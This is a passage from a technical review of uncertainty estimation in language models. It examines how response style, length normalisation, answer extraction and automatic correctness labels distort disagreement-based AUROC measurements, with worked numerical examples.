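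Vashurin and colleagues' results on AmbigQA showed that ambiguity does not always increase disagreement. Models may all use the same common interpretation or give the same well-known answer.

### Agreement without knowledge

Models can also agree because they have learned the same mistake. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examines this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58. Classifiers that used the model's internal activity reached 0.77 to 0.92, so that activity contained information about errors that the model's repeated answers did not reveal.

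Adding other models may not help much with such questions. Hamidieh and colleagues saw one of their smallest gains on TruthfulQA, perhaps because the other models' training text contained many of the same misconceptions. Style may also have contributed.

To isolate the effect of shared training, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* trains small character-level models up to a certain point, then continues training copies separately on the remaining data in different orders. According to the fitted curve, copies that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than fully independent models, and copies that share the first 90% disagree about 82% less. All the models have the same size and total amount of training, so the greater agreement comes from their shared training and not from greater knowledge.

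Commercial models from different companies are usually trained separately, but they share sources of text, and some are trained on other models' answers. Low disagreement among them may therefore reflect similar training.

Two position papers from 2026 object more generally to treating agreement as a sign of reliability. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current scores measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. Hoche and colleagues cite the other, *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*, which Hoche wrote with a larger group. The objection would apply even if a comparison rule removed all differences in style.

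### Why fixed forms do not reveal style's share

Fixed-form tests show that some between-model disagreement concerns substance. To find how much of the disagreement in free text comes from style, one would have to score the same responses in full and after extraction. If these scores are $D_{\text{full}}$ and $D_{\text{answer}}$, and extraction makes no mistakes, the share that comes from style and other material besides the answer is

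$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{answer}}}{D_{\text{full}}}$$

A multiple-choice test measures neither quantity, because it requires a different response. The options may help a model recognise an answer that it couldn't recall unaided, which can change disagreement for reasons other than style. Suppose disagreement is 0.40 when models write freely, 0.30 between the answers extracted from that text, and 0.10 when the models choose from four options. Style then accounts for 25% of the free-text disagreement, but using the multiple-choice result instead of the extracted answers would put its share at 75%.

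A fixed form can also increase disagreement. Two models that would both decline to answer a question may guess different letters if the prompt requires a choice. Many multiple-choice studies also record only one answer per model, so they can't separate disagreement between models from variation within each model.

Tomov and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned ensembles doesn't settle the question either. The two kinds of ensemble ranked TriviaQA questions about equally well, which suggests that tuning did little harm there. But grouping the answers by meaning may already have removed most of the effect of style, and tuning can change the answers themselves. Two ensembles can also rank questions equally well even if their members disagree by different amounts.

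Wei and colleagues varied the rule for comparing programs written for the same problems. Entropy correlated more strongly with correctness when they grouped programs by behaviour than when they used any of four alternatives, including an entailment model and embeddings of the code. In the abstention test, an entailment model applied to one model's programs accepted about 5% of the successes when it accepted 5% of the failures, which is no better than chance. Comparing the text of programs therefore lost information that their behaviour revealed. But these tests measured how well entropy predicted correctness, not how much of the disagreement disappeared when the form of the code was ignored.

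## Whether removing style helps to find wrong answers

Removing style lowers the measured disagreement between models that give the same answer, but this doesn't necessarily make wrong answers easier to find. Halving every question's score would also lower measured disagreement, and it would leave the questions ranked in the same order. Removing style helps only if it makes wrong answers more likely to score above right ones.

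### When style changes the ranking

In an example with four questions, the two right answers have uncertainty scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and the two wrong answers have 0.4 and 0.5. Both wrong answers score higher than both right ones, so the AUROC is 1. The table shows what happens if style adds to some or all of the scores.

| Effect of style | Right answers | Wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
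| None | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5 | 1 |
| Adds 0.3 to every score | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.8 | 1 |
| Adds 0.4 to the first right answer only | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.625 |

In the last row, the right answer at 0.2 is still below both wrong answers, which gives two correctly ordered pairs. The other right answer is above one wrong answer and tied with the other, and a tie counts as half a correct pair. That makes 2.5 correct pairs out of 4, or 0.625. Style therefore makes the ranking worse when its effect varies with the question.

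A style effect that varies between answers can also help to find the wrong ones. Suppose the right answers scored 0.1 and 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.2 and 0.5, giving an AUROC of 0.75. If style added 0.3 to the first wrong answer's score, the AUROC would rise to 1, and removing the effect of style would return it to 0.75. This could happen if models write more when they lack an answer, as Zhang and colleagues' results on verbose replies suggest.

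A consistent style can raise the cluster-based score where models agree but not where they already disagree completely, so its effect can vary. Similarity-based scores have more room to increase, so a consistent style may come closer to adding the same amount to each score.

### Fixed thresholds

A system that abstains above a score of 0.3 would handle the first row of the table perfectly. In the second row it would decline all four questions, even though the AUROC is still 1. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would fix this.

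Developers need questions with known answers to choose a threshold. They usually pick one that reaches the desired performance on those questions, then apply it to new ones. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) describes this procedure and examines how well 19 uncertainty methods work when the new questions differ from the old ones. A change in style could make a threshold unreliable even if the questions stay the same. If a company updates one of the compared models and the new version writes longer answers, disagreement may rise on every question, and the old threshold would reject answers it used to accept. Extraction would reduce this risk but not remove it, since Nakkiran and colleagues found many tuned models overconfident even after extraction.

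Using a single threshold for several kinds of task causes a similar problem. If one task has the scores in the first row and another has those in the second, the AUROC is 1 within each task but 0.875 for both combined, because some right answers in the second task score as high as wrong answers in the first.

Hamidieh and colleagues found that adding between-model disagreement raised the AUROC by about 0.07 on average across their ten tasks and five models. When they pooled all the tasks and models, it rose by only 0.04, from 0.707 to 0.746. The pooled gain could be smaller partly because style affects measured disagreement more in some tasks than in others. Differences in difficulty, which within-model variation may already reflect, could also explain part of the gap.

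### Length in scores built on token probabilities

Some uncertainty scores use the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of its response. The negative logarithm of the whole response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so it grows with length. Dividing it by the number of tokens $T$ gives an average:

$$u_{\text{sum}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t \qquad u_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\,u_{\text{sum}}$$

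Perplexity is the exponential of this average and ranks responses in the same order.

Suppose one token in each response states the answer. The model gives this token a probability of 0.8 when the answer is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. Some responses contain only this token, and others contain 39 more tokens, each with a probability of 0.9.

| Response | Sum | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
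| Right, 1 token | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Right, 40 tokens | 4.332 | 0.108 |
| Wrong, 1 token | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| Wrong, 40 tokens | 5.313 | 0.133 |

The sum makes the long right response look more doubtful than the short wrong one, while the average makes the long wrong response look less doubtful than the short right one, because 39 easy tokens dilute the one doubtful token. Each score has an AUROC of 0.75, whereas the probability of the answer token alone would give 1.

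*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same fault in classification, where a model chooses among labels of different lengths. Once a model has written "Business &", the word "Finance" is almost certain to follow, which raises the label's average probability whether or not the label suits the text.

Evidence is mixed on whether dividing by length helps in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tested one score with and without the division on five sets of short-answer questions about images. The AUROC changed by at most 0.01, so the division hardly affected how the score ranked answers. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, changed by up to 0.024, and not always in the same direction. That change could matter to a system that relies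 on the size of the score.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, compared methods on question answering, code and constrained writing. They conclude that dividing by length did harm in practically every setting except detecting scrambled inputs. But in some of their question-answering results, semantic entropy did better with the division, ranking among the three best methods in 56% of cases, compared with 12.5% without it. They suggest that the harm from dividing may explain why semantic entropy works well when it just counts the answers in each cluster, since counting ignores token probabilities.

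Scores that compare models can also depend on token probabilities. Gorbett and Jana use a second model's perplexity on the first model's answer, so the routine parts of a long answer can dilute a surprising fact. They also tried the average entropy of the second model's predictions, which measures its uncertainty about each next token regardless of which token the first model chose. When Mistral-7B checked TriviaQA answers that Llama-3-8B had based on a passage, this entropy had an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.825 for the second model's perplexity and 0.885 for Llama's own. But the entropy is also averaged over tokens, so extra text can dilute it too.

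Cross-model perplexity did less well on GSM8K, where models write out their working. For the four pairs of models that Gorbett and Jana highlight, the AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.70, compared with an average of 0.73 on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Dilution could explain the drop, but mathematics may also be harder for a second model to check in one reading.

### When the test favours wordy or brief answers

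To calculate an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are right. They usually check this with a program that compares each response with a reference answer, but style may affect that comparison too.

ROUGE-L, a common measure, counts the words of the reference that appear in the same order in the response. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that match, and precision (P) is the share of the response's words that match. The F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$. If the reference is "Paris", the response "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1, a precision of 1/6 and an F1 score of 0.29. Researchers often count a response as right only if its F1 score is above 0.5, so this one would count as wrong.

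Suppose there are six responses to the question. Two are "Paris", two are "The capital of France is Paris", one is "Lyon" and one is "The capital of France is Lyon". The right and wrong responses have the same mix of lengths, so length has an AUROC of 0.5 as an uncertainty score. But the program accepts only the two one-word "Paris" responses, so length has an AUROC of 0.875 when measured against the program's labels.

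Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analyse this problem in general. Let $A$ be the true AUROC, $a$ the share of "right" labels that are correct and $b$ the share of "wrong" labels that are correct. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, their formula simplifies to

$$\hat{A} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a + b - 1)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

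With $a = b = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every method's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so with enough data the better method still scores higher. The formula fails if length affects both the labels and the score, and more data doesn't remove the resulting bias. For example, if a program wrongly rejects long answers, the measured AUROC rises for a method that gives long answers high uncertainty and falls for one that gives them low uncertainty.

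To see how much this matters in practice, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods, including the probability of the whole response, perplexity, semantic entropy and probes of the model's internal activity. Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B answered questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA in one brief sentence. The researchers judged correctness in seven ways. Some count shared words, some compare embeddings, and two use a language model as a judge, either Qwen2.5-72B with a prompt or AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent.

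The ranking of the methods depended on how correctness was judged. Response probability, perplexity and the probes changed rank the most. Santilli and colleagues included response length as a baseline. It was competitive with the real methods when correctness was measured by word overlap or embeddings, but came last when a language model was the judge.

Four people assessed each of 450 responses by Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each dataset except SQuAD, to test which labels could be trusted. The two language-model judges agreed best with these people. ROUGE-L recall came next, when a response counted as correct only if it contained every word of the reference. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, but a response that listed several wrong answers beside the right one would also count as correct. ROUGE-L F1 agreed with people only at well-chosen thresholds, and the best threshold depended on the dataset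 and on how wordy the responses were.

Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using language-model judges after checking them against human labels. They warn that using the same model both to judge answers and in the uncertainty method could again link the two kinds of error. This may have happened in their own experiment, where they trained one of the probes on labels from the same Qwen judge that they later used to score it.

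Ielanskyi and colleagues found that answer length can do well as an uncertainty score even with better correctness labels. When they averaged over several language-model judges, length was among the three best of 14 uncertainty scores in 31% of cases. When they deliberately chose the most favourable way of judging correctness for each score, length's share rose to 56% and perplexity's rose from 12.5% to 44%. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief sentence, which may have left length too little room to vary with uncertainty.

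Other features of style can bias a test in the same way. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that entailment models often fail to match "20" with "twenty", which splits one answer into two clusters, so it converts numbers to digits before clustering. It also notes that standard measures of correctness penalise a full date when the reference gives only the year. An entailment model may also treat a full date and its year as different answers, as in Farquhar and colleagues' example of the BSkyB launch. The difference in form would then both raise a right answer's uncertainty score and get the answer labelled "wrong", which would make the score look better at finding wrong answers than it is.

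If the labelling program rejects right answers because they are long, a disagreement score that depends on length will seem to find errors. Answer extraction would remove that dependence and lower the measured AUROC, even if it made the score better at finding real errors.

### Subtracting the effect of length

Instead of dividing by length, one can estimate how a score usually changes with length and subtract that. This is the approach of Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*. They fit a straight line to the scores $u(y)$ of a set of responses, where $|y|$ is the length of response $y$:

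$$\hat{u}(y) = \alpha|y| + \beta$$

The corrected score, $u(y) - \hat{u}(y)$, is high if a response is more uncertain than other responses of the same length. Fitting the line doesn't require knowing which responses are right.

In the example with responses of 1 and 40 tokens, the line passes through the average score at each length. For the sum, these averages are 0.714 and 4.823. Subtracting them from the scores leaves −0.49 for both right responses and 0.49 for both wrong ones, so the AUROC rises from 0.75 to 1. The same correction raises the AUROC of the average per token to 1.

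The subtraction does harm when length really does indicate errors. If both right responses had 1 token and both wrong ones had 40, the line would pass through all four points. Every corrected score would be zero, and the AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.5. For tasks like this, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, $\hat{q}(y) = \delta|y| + \gamma$, to the quality of the responses and use

$$u(y) - \hat{u}(y) - \hat{q}(y)$$

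Subtracting the expected quality gives a response a higher uncertainty score if responses of its length tend to be worse. This restores the part of the length trend that reflects real errors. The second line, which predicts quality from length, requires responses of known quality only for fitting.

They tested the method on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and on EuroLLM 9B for translation only. The tasks were XSum summaries, GSM8K mathematics problems and eight sets of translations into English. On all the tasks, uncertainty based on the sum rose with length, while the average per token tended to fall, so dividing by length overcorrected. Longer GSM8K responses were less accurate and longer summaries were slightly better, so the researchers used the second line for these two tasks but not for translation.

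The measure of success is the prediction–rejection ratio, which shows how much the average quality of the remaining responses improves as the most uncertain ones are rejected. The ratio is 0 if responses are rejected in random order and 1 if the worst are always rejected first. The table shows the average gain from the correction, where translation quality is measured with Comet.

| Uncertainty score | Translation | Summaries | Mathematics |
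|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Average per token | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Word overlap among sampled responses | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Some individual gains were much larger. For Llama's translations from Finnish, the ratio for the sum rose from 0.19 to 0.47. In mathematics, the ratio for the average per token rose from 0.30 to 0.38 with Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 with Gemma. Using curves instead of straight lines gave no consistent further benefit.

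The measure in the last row of the table is the closest to a disagreement score because it compares responses with one another. The correction barely improved it on two of the three tasks. On translation, its trend with length was already weak. On GSM8K, it rose with length at about the rate that accuracy fell, so the correction replaced one trend with a similar one. But all the responses in each comparison came from one base model, so these results don't show what would happen with tuned models that habitually write at different lengths.

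The results for translation also depend on the claim that translation quality is unrelated to length. Vashurin and colleagues say that most of the relationships they tested were not statistically significant, but 45 of the 72 in their table are significant at the 0.05 level. The trends in quality were mostly much weaker than the trend in the sum, but about as strong as the trend in the average per token. The direction of the quality trend sometimes depended on the metric used.

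*Penalizing Length* (2025) finds that automatic metrics for estimating translation quality have a systematic length bias, which larger models did not remove. When the researchers trained one such metric to predict errors per unit of length, the bias shrank for texts of more than three segments. If the metrics in the translation experiments had a similar bias, part of the measured gain could come from matching that bias instead of finding bad translations. The sum still had an average gain with all three metrics, 0.09 with two of them and 0.18 with the third.

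### Length correction compared with answer extraction

Correcting a disagreement score for length can't recover information that the comparison rule has already lost. Suppose two models answer two questions, one with a single word each time and the other with a 100-word paragraph. Their answers agree on the first question and contradict each other on the second. A rule that always treats a one-word reply and a paragraph as different gives both questions a disagreement score of 0.693. Because the reply lengths are the same for both questions, a length correction subtracts the same amount from each score and leaves them tied. Extracting the answers from the replies before comparing them gives a score of 0 for the first question and 0.693 for the second.

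Length correction also leaves in place other features of style, such as bold text, tone and favourite words, unless they vary with length. Extraction removes all of these, but it needs a short answer to extract. Length correction can be applied to translations and summaries, takes almost no compute, and can keep the part of the variation in length that predicts errors.

With several models, it isn't obvious which response length to correct for. One could fit measured disagreement against the difference in length between two models' responses. If one model always wrote about twenty times as much as the other, that difference would be nearly constant on a logarithmic scale, so the fit would reveal little about how disagreement changes with length. The correction would be more useful where the difference varied with the question. Vashurin and colleagues did not test this because they worked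 with one model at a time.

Extracting answers can also introduce errors when responses are long. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compares answers that a program extracted from mathematics responses with the verdicts of a language-model judge. Two unambiguous rules, which accept only a boxed answer or a response that contains nothing but the answer, conflicted with the judge on 20 of 44,982 responses. Two looser rules, which take a number from an answer-like phrase or from the last line, accounted for the other 463 conflicts. Typically, the program had picked up an intermediate result from a long derivation.

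The program used the looser rules on 46% of responses when models reasoned at length and on 26% when they did not. Agreement with the judge was half a percentage point lower for the longer responses, but the gap disappeared when the researchers kept only the unambiguous extractions. This difference is small, but a model that writes long derivations and rarely boxes its answer would have a disproportionate share of the extraction errors.

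### The missing test

No published test appears to compare the AUROC of between-model disagreement before and after answer extraction on the same responses. Hoche and colleagues' trained comparison rule produced gains, but these concern one model's answers at a time, not disagreement between models.

Hamidieh and colleagues came close to testing this in an additional experiment. They asked their five models to justify their answers in free text on three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The tasks were to evaluate logical expressions, work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and sort words alphabetically. Adding between-model disagreement improved the AUROC in 10 of 15 combinations of model and task. It helped all five models on the pronoun task, where Qwen's AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.81, but only two on logical expressions.

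Hamidieh and colleagues scored only the full responses. Since a logical expression is either true or false, a program could easily have reduced those responses to one word and repeated the calculation. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement can be useful with style left in, but not whether removing style would have made it more useful.

Such a test would need reliable labels for which answers are wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single language-model judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many of the differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it. Using the same labels for both versions of the score would cancel some of this noise, but not a judge's preference for a particular style. The test could avoid that bias by starting with tasks that a program can mark exactly, such as mathematics with whole-number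 answers, and having the program mark only the final answer.
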